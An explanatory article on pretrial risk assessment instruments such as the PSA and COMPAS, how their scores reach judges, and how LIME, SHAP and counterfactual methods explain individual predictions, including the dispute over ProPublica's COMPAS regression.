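# Explaining a single defendant's risk score: opaque models, local explanations and the judges who read them

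## What a risk score is and how it reaches a judge

In the United States and several other countries, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and boards deciding on parole, often receive a risk score along with the file. A risk score is a number or band that gives a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again, based on what happened to other people with similar records. It is produced by a risk assessment instrument, which consists of the questions, weights, comparison group, cut-offs and the report that goes to the judge. Some instruments fit on one page, and anyone with the defendant's record can recompute the result. Others are black boxes, models whose workings their users cannot inspect. A judge who wants to know why a black box gave a defendant a particular score needs someone to produce an explanation afterwards, and that explanation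 can misdescribe the model or be misleading even when it is accurate.

### Where scores enter a criminal case

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Justice Department overview of state practice, sorts risk assessment tools by six decision points: pretrial, jail, prison, release, parole and probation. Pretrial tools inform the choice between release and detention, release tools inform parole boards, and the rest mostly help staff plan cases and supervision. Scores also reach sentencing judges, as in the Wisconsin case of *Loomis*, where a defendant challenged the use of one on due-process grounds. But Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, consider the tools' role in sentencing minor, because American law punishes people for what they have already done, whereas bail and parole decisions depend on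 a forecast.

The use of risk scores before trial is still spreading. Petis (2026), of the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 23 states besides Hawaii whose bail laws include pretrial risk assessment. The most visible instrument is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is supported by the initiative Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). In mid-2026 APPR's *Implementing the PSA* listed four whole states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere as users. The newest users, most of them in New Mexico, started in 2025 or 2026. Wang and colleagues point to instruments abroad, in Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

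### The Public Safety Assessment, step by step

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, created the PSA in 2013 from 1.5 million cases in nearly 300 US jurisdictions. According to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, only about half of those cases were usable. In the others the data were incomplete or the defendant had stayed in jail, and nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have come to court. The developers therefore built the PSA from data on people whom judges had released.

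Scoring starts with a member of staff, who looks up the defendant's record and answers questions on nine factors. Software then adds up points for three separate outcomes. In APPR's *How the PSA Works*, "failure to appear" means a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" means any arrest during pretrial release, and the third outcome is an arrest for a violent offence. The weights are public, and NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the national association of criminal defence lawyers, set them out compactly:

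| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
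| Missed hearing in the past two years | 2 (4 if two or more) | 1 (2 if two or more) | – |
| Missed hearing before that | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence of 14 days or more in custody | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

(The row for a conviction of either kind reuses the two rows above it, so there are ten rows for nine factors.)

The software then converts the totals. Failure-to-appear points and new-arrest points each become a score from 1 to 6. For new arrests, 0 points gives a score of 1, 1–2 a 2, 3–4 a 3, 5–6 a 4, 7–8 a 5, and 9 or more a 6. The violence flag is on if the last column totals four or more points and off otherwise.

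In an invented example, police arrest a 30-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one hearing last year. These give him 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points for failure to appear, which converts to a score of 4. For new arrest they give him 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points, which also converts to a score of 4. He has two points towards the violence flag, too few to trigger it.

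APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid staff to do this sum by hand, to avoid errors, but require every report to show the nine answers and the three results. A defence lawyer who has the grid can therefore check the arithmetic quickly. The PSA is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough that a person can follow every step and recompute the results.

The scores are not yet a recommendation. For that, each jurisdiction draws up its own table, called a release conditions matrix or decision-making framework, with one score along each side and a release level in each cell. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, describe how courts, prosecutors and public defenders settle the cells together, with an eye to local policy, statute and the resources at hand. The shoplifter, with his two 4s, shows how much depends on this step:

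- In the Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) he lands on Level 2 of three, which means court reminders and a monthly check-in.
- The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment*, from California, puts him on Level 1, the lowest.
- In the matrix of the City of New Orleans he is at Risk Level 4 of five.
- Arizona's version, in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Decision Making Framework (DMF) Matrix* (2015), adds the two scores. His total of 8 falls in the orange band, the most restrictive of three levels of release with conditions.

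The comparison is rough because the conditions attached to each level vary from place to place. Still, with the same nine answers, one man ranks at the bottom of one scale and near the top of another.

Local rules can also change a defendant's level without changing his scores. Montana starts anyone with a second drunk-driving charge at Level 2 or above, and New Orleans adds a level when the violence flag is on. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against automatic increases for serious charges because they undercut the research behind the tool. It also advises against any matrix that recommends detention. Yet Yacoby and colleagues report that New Jersey's framework recommends "no release" for a murder charge whatever the PSA scores. The judge sees the scores, the nine answers and the suggested conditions on one report, which the prosecutor and the defence also see in most places.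 The judge may depart from the suggestion.

### COMPAS

The other instrument that dominates the debate is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, now called equivant. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) made it widely known with *Machine Bias*, a journalistic investigation in which they accused it of racial bias. COMPAS assessors collect much more information than PSA assessors do. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, count 137 variables that the company collects through a questionnaire, some about criminal record and some about circumstances, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage.

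Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the general form of the calculation. Answers feed into subscales, and the score for violent recidivism is a weighted sum:

violent risk = −(w × age) − (w × age at first arrest) + (w × history of violence) + (w × vocational and educational problems) + (w × history of noncompliance)

Each w stands for a weight, possibly a different one each time, and the guide gives no values for them, so a reader cannot reproduce the scores in its example. The company illustrates the weights' effect with a 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33, has five past arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offences, and ranks in the top tenth for history of violence. His violent-risk score is 3 out of 10, largely because of his age. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be 8.

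The defendant's score, from 1 to 10, is a rank based on a comparison group, the "norm group". Northpointe divides the group's raw scores into ten roughly equal parts, ordered from lowest to highest, and the defendant's rank is the number of the part his raw score would fall into. Ranks 1–4 are low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high, so a "high" defendant has a raw score in about the top 30% for the norm group the agency chose. In 2012 Northpointe offered eight norm groups, divided by sex and by setting (prison or parole, jail, probation, or a mixture).

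The choice of comparison group affects the score. A comparison report on Wisconsin's data, published by the privacy group EPIC, found that people under community supervision scored lower than the mixed national comparison group and prisoners scored higher. The report recommended using a Wisconsin comparison group instead. A probationer ranked against other probationers will tend to look riskier than one ranked against a group that includes prisoners, even if the two gave identical answers.

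None of this is easy to see on the page the court gets. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, a sample report from 2006, shows horizontal bars on a scale from 1 to 10, under the headings low, medium and high.

### What "60% risk" means

A 60% risk of rearrest means that police rearrested about 60 of every 100 people with similar records whom courts had released. The figure doesn't show whether this defendant resembles the 60 who were rearrested or the 40 who weren't. Northpointe acknowledges in its guide that its scales identify "groups of high-risk offenders - not a particular high-risk individual".

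The percentage is still useful, because a judge who has to decide today is better off knowing that it is 60 and not 10. Insurers price policies on this kind of knowledge. But the group behind the percentage is more varied than "people like him" suggests. On the PSA's new-arrest scale, a 22-year-old with a pending charge and no convictions has five points. So does a 50-year-old with a misdemeanour conviction, a violent felony conviction, a past jail term and nothing pending. Both get a score of 4 and the same percentage. The score doesn't reflect anything the questions leave out, such as a new job or a sick parent, even if the judge knows about it.

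The percentage also depends on where and when the data were collected. Among Montana cases that closed between 2023 and 2025, 46% of people with the top new-arrest score, a 6, stayed arrest-free. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix* gives 70% for the same score. Some courts do not have their own figures yet. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, printed percentages from the PSA's development and validation sites until local data became available.

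Grouping scores into bands hides even more detail. When New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, tracked people on probation who had COMPAS scores, it found that police had rearrested 16.9% of the low group, 32.7% of the medium group and 53.8% of the high group. The rate rose with each band, so the tool clearly separates people by risk. Yet about 46 of every 100 people in the high group were not rearrested, which a busy reader would probably not expect from the label "high risk".

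Statistics cannot determine what score should count as "high" risk. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of threshold normative, because a lower threshold labels more people high risk who would have stayed out of trouble, while a higher one misses more people who would get into trouble. The federal Bureau of Prisons sets different thresholds for men and women. Under its *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*, a general score of 45 makes a man high risk and a woman medium risk.

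An arrest is an imperfect sign of what the defendant did, because people commit offences that never lead to an arrest, and police arrest people who turn out to have done nothing. The PSA's new-arrest measure includes citations and summonses as well as arrests that end in custody. Where police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and the difference will appear in their scores as higher risk. Wang and colleagues used a stricter measure for their models, a new charge that ends in conviction. This excludes arrests that came to nothing but still misses undetected offences.

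### Secrecy and complexity

When people call COMPAS a black box, they conflate secrecy with complexity, two problems that Rudin and colleagues distinguish. A formula is secret if its owner will not disclose it, and complex if it has so many parts that a person could not follow it even knowing every weight. Publishing the formula would solve only the first problem. The PSA's formula is public and simple enough for a person to follow.

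COMPAS is secret, but it is less clear whether it is complex. Rudin and colleagues studied this from outside, using data from Broward County, Florida. They looked for the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, for whom age is nearly the only thing left in the sum. If the company's description were right, these lowest scores would fall along a straight line, but the line bends. Each extra year lowers the general score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, then by about 0.032 up to 50, and by about 0.021 after that.

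So the documentation seems to be wrong about age, although the team calls its reconstruction a conjecture and says that only the company could confirm it. Even with a nonlinear age term, the proposed formula is fairly simple. It is a sum of separate terms, and Northpointe's own table lists just 25 items behind the general recidivism score and 28 behind the violent one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also think the reconstructions suggest something close to an ordinary linear model. If equivant published the weights, a patient lawyer could quite possibly work through them. Checking the answers that went in would be harder, since a typing error is easier to miss among dozens of items than among nine.

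Truly complex models are rare in this field, and most instruments in use rest on older statistical methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one deployed tool built with advanced machine learning, and it was used by Pennsylvania's parole board, not a court. The tool was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's definition of machine learning would also cover a score from a language model, so by their account no court was using one of those either. Their search was not exhaustive and relied heavily on American studies in English, so they could have missed a pilot project.

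The usual remedy for a secret or complex model is a local explanation, an after-the-fact account of why the model gave a particular person a particular output. A common way to produce one is with a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box's outputs. The shoplifter needs neither, because 3 + 1 + 1 fully explains his five points, but a defendant with an 8 from COMPAS has no such sum to look at.

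## How a single prediction is explained after the fact

Three methods of producing a local explanation are especially common. LIME fits a simple formula to the black box's outputs for profiles close to the defendant's. SHAP divides the defendant's score among inputs such as age and prior arrests. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. All three methods feed the model profiles of people who may not exist and compare the outputs with the defendant's score.

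### An invented defendant

The methods are easiest to follow on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a court uses one with three yes-or-no inputs, each counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Y stands for being under 23, P for having three or more prior arrests, and F for having missed a court date. The risk of rearrest, in percent, is

risk = 20 + 10Y + 10P + 10F + 30YP

and 50 or more counts as high. The last term adds 30 points only if a defendant is both under 23 and has three or more prior arrests. The invented defendant has all three inputs, so he scores 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 30 = 80.

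Three yes-or-no inputs allow eight profiles:

| Inputs present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Y, P or F alone | 30 |
| Y and F, or P and F | 40 |
| Y and P | 70 |
| All three | 80 |

Unlike the PSA's new-arrest points, which add up, the invented model has a joint term that makes its scores harder to explain. Even someone who can read the formula can't say whether to attribute the 30 extra points to the defendant's age or to his arrests. The three methods treat those points differently.

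### LIME: a simple formula for the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model, because it uses only inputs and outputs. The idea is that a model may be far too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply among people who closely resemble one defendant. The software goes through four steps:

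1. It generates many artificial profiles by altering the defendant's inputs.
2. It runs each profile through the black box and records the output.
3. It gives each profile a weight, which is larger the closer the profile is to the defendant.
4. It fits a surrogate model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the recorded outputs. Errors on heavily weighted profiles count for more.

In symbols, with f for the black box and g for the surrogate, the software looks for the g that minimises

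Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the artificial profiles z. The closeness weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the defendant and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, in practice often a cap on the number of inputs the explanation can include. The coefficients of the fitted surrogate are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 artificial profiles to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

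LIME has a version for tables of numbers, such as criminal records. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes its default settings. The software first divides each numerical input into bins, normally four, with about a quarter of the training data in each. To make an artificial profile, it picks a bin at random for every input and draws a value from inside it. The profile's closeness weight depends only on how many inputs fall outside the defendant's bins. The explanation therefore gives weights to ranges, such as "age between 19 and 24", where a reader might expect a weight for age in general.

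Garreau and von Luxburg also checked LIME mathematically on models that people already understand. This check is useful because a method that failed on simple models would be hard to trust on complex ones. If the black box is itself a weighted sum, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and an input the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

For the invented defendant, the smallest useful neighbourhood consists of his own profile and the three that differ from it in one input. The model gives 80 for his profile, 40 without Y, 40 without P and 70 without F. One weighted sum fits all four scores exactly:

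surrogate = −10 + 40Y + 40P + 10F

LIME therefore assigns 40 points to age, 40 to prior arrests and 10 to the missed court date in this neighbourhood. It counts the joint 30 points in full towards both Y and P, because a person otherwise like him would lose all 30 if he lacked either one.

The surrogate would give a person with none of the three inputs a risk of −10%, whereas the model gives 20%. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's. Ribeiro and colleagues, who designed LIME, accept this mismatch because they require fidelity only near the person whose score they are explaining. They suggest measuring fidelity on the artificial profiles and showing the reader the result.

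The analyst chooses how near counts as "near", and that choice affects the coefficients. If the analyst fits the surrogate to all eight profiles and halves a profile's weight for each input that differs from the defendant's, the coefficients become 30, 30 and 10. With equal weights, they become 25, 25 and 10. A narrower neighbourhood gives more weight to people almost identical to the defendant, nearly all of whom have the other half of the risky combination.

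Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME partly to catch bad models. They applied it to a program that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation for one post gave large weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Anyone who knew the subject could see from this that the program had learned quirks of its training data, which no one could have seen from the accuracy figure alone.

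### Shapley values and SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP starts from a game theory problem about how to divide a joint gain. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. When two employees are valuable mainly as a pair, it is not obvious how much each should get. The Shapley value gives each employee the average increase in profit when that person arrives, taken over all the orders in which the staff could arrive.

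In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the idea to models and called the method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The inputs replace the employees, and the model's output replaces the profit. The result is a feature attribution, a local explanation that divides a score among the inputs.

A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with a value from a reference point. In the simplest version, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls Baseline Shapley, the reference point is a single profile. "Adding" an input then means switching it from the reference person's value to the defendant's.

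Take as reference a person with none of the three inputs, who scores 20. Three inputs can be added in six orders, and each row below shows how many points each input adds when its turn comes:

| Order | Y adds | P adds | F adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, P, F | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Y, F, P | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| F, Y, P | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| P, Y, F | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| P, F, Y | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| F, P, Y | 40 | 10 | 10 |
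| **Average** | **25** | **25** | **10** |

Whichever of Y and P comes later gets the joint 30 points. Each comes later in half of the orders, so on average each gets its own 10 points plus 15 of the 30.

The general formula groups together the orders that have the same inputs in place before input i arrives. Writing S for that group of inputs, |S| for its size, n for the number of inputs and v(S) for the model's output when only S has the defendant's values, the Shapley value of input i is

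φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves i out. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For Y there are four such groups. Y adds 10 to the empty group (weight 1/3), 40 to P alone (weight 1/6), 10 to F alone (weight 1/6), and 40 to P and F together (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is again 25.

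The attributions add up to 60, the gap between the defendant's 80 and the reference person's 20. Shapley values always account for the whole gap, which is much of their appeal. Lundberg and Lee combined this property with two further requirements. An absent input must get an attribution of zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input makes at least as much difference as before in every combination of the other inputs. They proved that, once "absent" is defined, only Shapley values satisfy all three conditions.

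The attributions depend on whom the defendant is compared with. Compared with a man of 30 who has three prior arrests and no missed court date, and who scores 30, the same defendant's attributions are 40 for Y, 0 for P and 10 for F. Prior arrests get 0 because the two men don't differ in them. These attributions and the earlier ones are both calculated correctly.

Analysts often use a whole dataset as the reference to avoid picking one person. According to Chen and colleagues, two approaches are by far the most common. The marginal approach fills in missing inputs with values from people in the dataset generally. The conditional approach uses only people who match the defendant on the inputs already in place, so a missing age is filled in from people with similar arrest records. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another approach, which generates the missing values from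 a causal model of how the inputs affect one another.

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, produced explanations of this kind for real defendants. They trained their own model on public records of 6,159 people with COMPAS scores from Florida, using age, three counts of earlier convictions and juvenile charges, and the type and degree of the current offence. For each defendant, readers saw one list of the inputs that pushed the score above the model's average output over its training data and another of those that pushed it below. Each list put the most important input first but did not show how many points any input contributed. A shorter version showed only the top item of each list.

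Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because the number of groups doubles with every extra input. Three inputs form eight groups, while the 25 items behind COMPAS's general recidivism score form more than 33 million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which is LIME with a particular choice of weights, estimates the values from a sample of groups. For the invented defendant, it would fit a weighted sum that must give exactly 20 for the reference person and 80 for the defendant, with the six profiles in between counting equally. The fit again yields 25, 25 and 10. For models built from decision trees, a faster program called TreeSHAP computes exact values. SHAP is still in everyday use. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), for example, applied it to a model that forecasts household electricity use.

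### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest different result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their standard example, a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have granted it on £45,000. She learns that the refusal depended on her income, but not how the bank's formula works.

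As an algorithm, this is a search. Let x be the person's actual profile and y′ the output that would count as a different result. The software looks for the profile x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures the distance between two profiles. For the invented defendant the condition is any score below 50, and distance can simply be the number of inputs changed. Without Y he scores 40, which is no longer high. Without P he also scores 40. Without F he scores 70, which is still high. There are therefore two one-step counterfactuals: he would not have been high risk if he had been 23 or older, or if he had had fewer than three prior arrests.

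Real data require a subtler measure of distance. Suppose the model receives the defendant's age, 21, and his number of prior arrests, three. He would leave the high band if he were two years older or had one fewer arrest, but it isn't obvious which change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues divide each difference by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely that input typically varies. If this were 8 years for age and 2 for arrests, the distances would be 2/8 = 0.25 and 1/2 = 0.5, and the software would report the change in age as the closest counterfactual. Another measure could reverse the order, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

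They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For one black student with an exam score of 28, the software reported that the predicted grade would have been average if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. The explanation showed that the model used race. At first the software produced meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 on a scale where only 0 and 1 exist, so the team restricted it to those two values.

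Because the PSA has only nine factors, Yacoby and colleagues could have their program check every possible combination. It kept those that were internally consistent, differed from the defendant's in a single edit and led to a different release recommendation. These explanations covered the points table and the release matrix together, and included changes for the worse as well as for the better. They did not alter the decisions of the judges who read them. Ibrahim and colleagues used DiCE, a software library that generates varied counterfactuals, and showed three for each defendant. In one version any of the six inputs could change, while in another only age, prior convictions and the degree of the charge could.

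The loan applicant can try to earn more, but the defendant can't undo an arrest and can only wait to turn 23. He can still use the explanation to check his file. If one of his three arrests belongs to another man with the same name, his correct score is 40. A counterfactual describes how the model's output depends on its inputs, which Wachter and colleagues stress can be stated without knowing what causes what. It does not show whether he would be less likely to be rearrested at 23.

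### Three answers to three questions

The numbers from the three methods look as though they compete, but they belong to different questions:

| Method | Question | Answer for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Among people very like him, how much does the score depend on each input? | 40 for Y, 40 for P, 10 for F |
| SHAP | How much of the gap between his score and the reference score is due to each input? | 25 for Y, 25 for P, 10 for F |
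| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have taken him out of the high band? | Being 23 or older, or having fewer than three prior arrests |

A lawyer who wants to know how the score would change if the age on file were wrong needs the figure of 40, because correcting the age would lower the score by 40 points. SHAP's 25 comes from splitting the joint points so that the total is right, and correcting any single entry in this defendant's file would not change his score by 25. A reader who confuses the two figures will be misled even though the software made no mistake. Methods can also conflict in ways that are harder to reconcile.

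LIME and SHAP describe the score, while a counterfactual describes the decision that follows from it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) emphasizes this distinction and shows that an input can have a large weight in the score without affecting the decision. For example, lowering the cut-off in the invented model from 50 to 35 doesn't change the defendant's attributions, and Y still has a share as large as any. But removing either Y or P alone leaves him at 40, which now counts as high. To get below 35, he would have to differ in any two inputs, and one of them could be the missed court date that seemed minor. Local officials often choose the cut-offs, as they do with release matrices, so a counterfactual can change from one county to the next while the model stays the same.

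### What access each method needs

LIME needs query access to the model, which means being able to submit profiles and read the outputs as often as necessary, but it doesn't need the model's formula. The tabular version also needs summary figures for the training data (the bin limits and the typical values within each bin), which an analyst can supply by hand.

The general form of SHAP also needs only queries to the model and a reference person or dataset. Faster versions use the model's internals: TreeSHAP reads the decision trees, and the shortcut for a weighted sum uses the coefficients. Chen and colleagues write that methods built for one type of model are much faster, while methods that only query the model work on any type but give somewhat different results from run to run because they rely on random samples.

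Counterfactual programs vary the most in how much access to the model they need. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes three levels. Some programs need the complete model, for instance to trace every branch of a decision tree. Others need only its gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, which exist only for models whose output varies smoothly. The rest need only to query the model, and work by trial and error. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) considers full access the more realistic assumption for people who explain models, presumably because they tend to work for the model's owner.

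In a criminal case, the defence is often the side that most wants an explanation, but a defence lawyer with a COMPAS report has only one profile and one set of scores, which is too little for any of the three methods. To use them, the lawyer would need the company or the court to run altered profiles. Failing that, an expert could work from scores already on record, as Rudin and colleagues did in Florida, by fitting a surrogate to thousands of past cases and explaining that instead.

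## Why a convincing explanation can misdescribe the model

A surrogate fitted to recorded scores can match nearly all of them and still be wrong about how they were produced. Suppose a court's tool labels people high risk if they have three or more prior arrests, and uses no other information. An outside analyst has the labels and addresses of 100 defendants but not their arrest records. Fifty of them live in a heavily policed district, and 45 of those 50 have three or more arrests. Only 5 of the other 50 do. The analyst's best rule is "high risk if from the district". It matches the tool's label for 90 of the defendants, although the tool doesn't use addresses.

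The rule's fidelity is therefore 90%. Faithfulness is stricter, because it requires an explanation to use the same inputs as the model, in the same way. The district rule isn't faithful at all. The ten mismatches are the smaller problem, because anyone who compares the labels will find them. For the 45 people from the district with long records, the rule gives the right label for the wrong reason, and comparing labels on the recorded cases won't reveal that.

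An analyst who could query the tool would see that resubmitting one of those 45 profiles with a different address leaves the label unchanged. LIME runs roughly this kind of test, because its artificial profiles combine inputs in ways that real people seldom do. The danger of being misled by an explanation is greatest for people who can't query the model, such as an expert for the defence.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. If one explanation in ten is wrong, a reader can't tell whether the one they are reading is. This seems too strong for explanations that cover only profiles close to one person's. The narrowest LIME fit for the invented defendant matched the model on all four profiles, and the statement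 that he would score 40 if he were 23 or older is true. But Rudin's other objection, that an explanation can give the same outputs as the model for different reasons, is harder to answer. Her main example is the best-known analysis of COMPAS.

### The dispute over ProPublica's regression

When Angwin and colleagues accused COMPAS of racial bias, part of their evidence was a regression, a formula fitted to show how the scores varied with several characteristics at once. (They also compared error rates, which raise a separate question about the whole instrument.) ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the details. The team took 6,172 defendants from Broward County and modelled the odds that a person's general recidivism score was medium or high rather than low. The inputs were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour,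 and whether the person reoffended within two years. Leaving out sex and the smaller racial groups, the fitted formula was

log-odds = −1.526 + 0.477 (if black) + 0.269 × priors + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) − 0.311 (if misdemeanour) + 0.686 (if reoffended)

For a white man between 25 and 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later offence, only the constant remains, which gives an 18% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man with the same details, the chance is 26%. The second figure is 1.45 times the first before rounding, which matches ProPublica's headline finding that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score (77% for violent recidivism). The ratio varies between defendants. If both men had five priors, the chances would be 45% and 57%, making the black man about a quarter more likely to get the higher score.

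ProPublica's methods article described this result by calling race "quite predictive of a higher score", which is a statement about COMPAS's outputs. The news story went further, describing a test that "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, age and other factors. A reader of the story could easily conclude that COMPAS used race or a proxy for it.

Within months, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the report used faulty statistics and failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin wrote that ProPublica had built a surrogate that depended on race and then accused the black box of depending on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to compensate for errors in how it models age.

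Later work on COMPAS and age shows how this could have happened. ProPublica's regression sorted defendants into three age bands and treated everyone in a band as if they were the same age. In the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues, the raw violence score falls by about 0.205 a year up to the age of 22 and then by 0.070 a year until the mid-thirties. The score therefore drops by about one raw point between 18 and 25, entirely within ProPublica's youngest band. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on the whole than white ones. If they were also younger within the bands, the regression would have attributed some of the effect of their age to their race.

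In their 2018 preprint criticizing ProPublica's analysis, Rudin and colleagues wrongly said that it assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published table shows that it used three age bands. Rudin and colleagues corrected the description in the 2020 version of the paper and kept their conclusion. Their criticism still holds, because three flat steps fit a steep curve badly, but the error shows how easily people misdescribe a model even when all its coefficients are public.

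Rudin and colleagues then tested how much COMPAS depended on race after they subtracted their estimated age curve from the general score. They used four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history and age at first arrest, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%. They hypothesized that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

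This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an input can matter to individuals while adding little to overall accuracy. Adding race to the linear model cut the error from 0.573 to 0.562. About half the defendants were black, so if race made a difference of d points between otherwise similar defendants, adding it would reduce the squared error by roughly d²/4. The actual reduction, 0.573² − 0.562², implies a d of about 0.22 raw points. By the team's estimate, a younger defendant would need to be four years older to lose that many points. The calculation is rough and doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, since the difference could come from inputs missing from the data.

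The team lacked many of the inputs, including all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse, and it expected both groups of items to be highly correlated with race. If COMPAS relies heavily on the question about finding a job above minimum wage, black defendants could score higher without race appearing in the formula. So ProPublica did not establish that race itself has an effect inside COMPAS, but its critics did not rule out an effect from stand-ins for race. Wang and colleagues, who include two of these critics, later wrote that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", citing the critics' own paper, Flores and colleagues, and a report by the company.

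### What the company and ProPublica's defenders replied

Two Northpointe representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the formula in the practitioners' guide was a "clearly informal description" and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and answer, "It is an equation!" They take the reply as a sign that COMPAS does transform age before weighting it, as they had conjectured. They also say the company described COMPAS as a logistic regression, the same general type of formula that ProPublica had fitted, with a small set of transformed inputs.

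The company had a better point about criminal history. Rudin and colleagues had used the number of prior charges and found surprisingly little connection between criminal history and the general score. Northpointe said that COMPAS counts arrests. When the team redid the analysis with arrests, a clearer pattern appeared, and they accepted that cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. One fact about the inputs had noticeably changed an outside reconstruction. In 2018, the company had similarly objected in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* that a paper had counted all 137 questionnaire items as inputs to the risk score, when most of them assess a person's needs.

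Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables and the scoring process. That may well be true, but as Rudin and colleagues replied, the person with the score is the defendant, not the agency.

ProPublica stood by its analysis in a published response to the company in July 2016. The best defence of the regression is that it could show, without copying the formula, that black defendants in Broward County got higher scores than white defendants who were similar on the recorded measures. A county deciding whether to buy COMPAS would want to know that, whatever the cause. This defence supports the methods article's wording but not the claim to have isolated the effect of race, because coarse age bands and missing questionnaire items could each produce the same coefficient. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they could find the flaws only because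 ProPublica published its data and code.

A single surrogate was perhaps the wrong tool for the question anyway. Rudin and colleagues point to work by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), who considered all models of a given type that imitate COMPAS well and looked for those that depend most and least on race. The range between them shows uncertainty that a single coefficient would hide.

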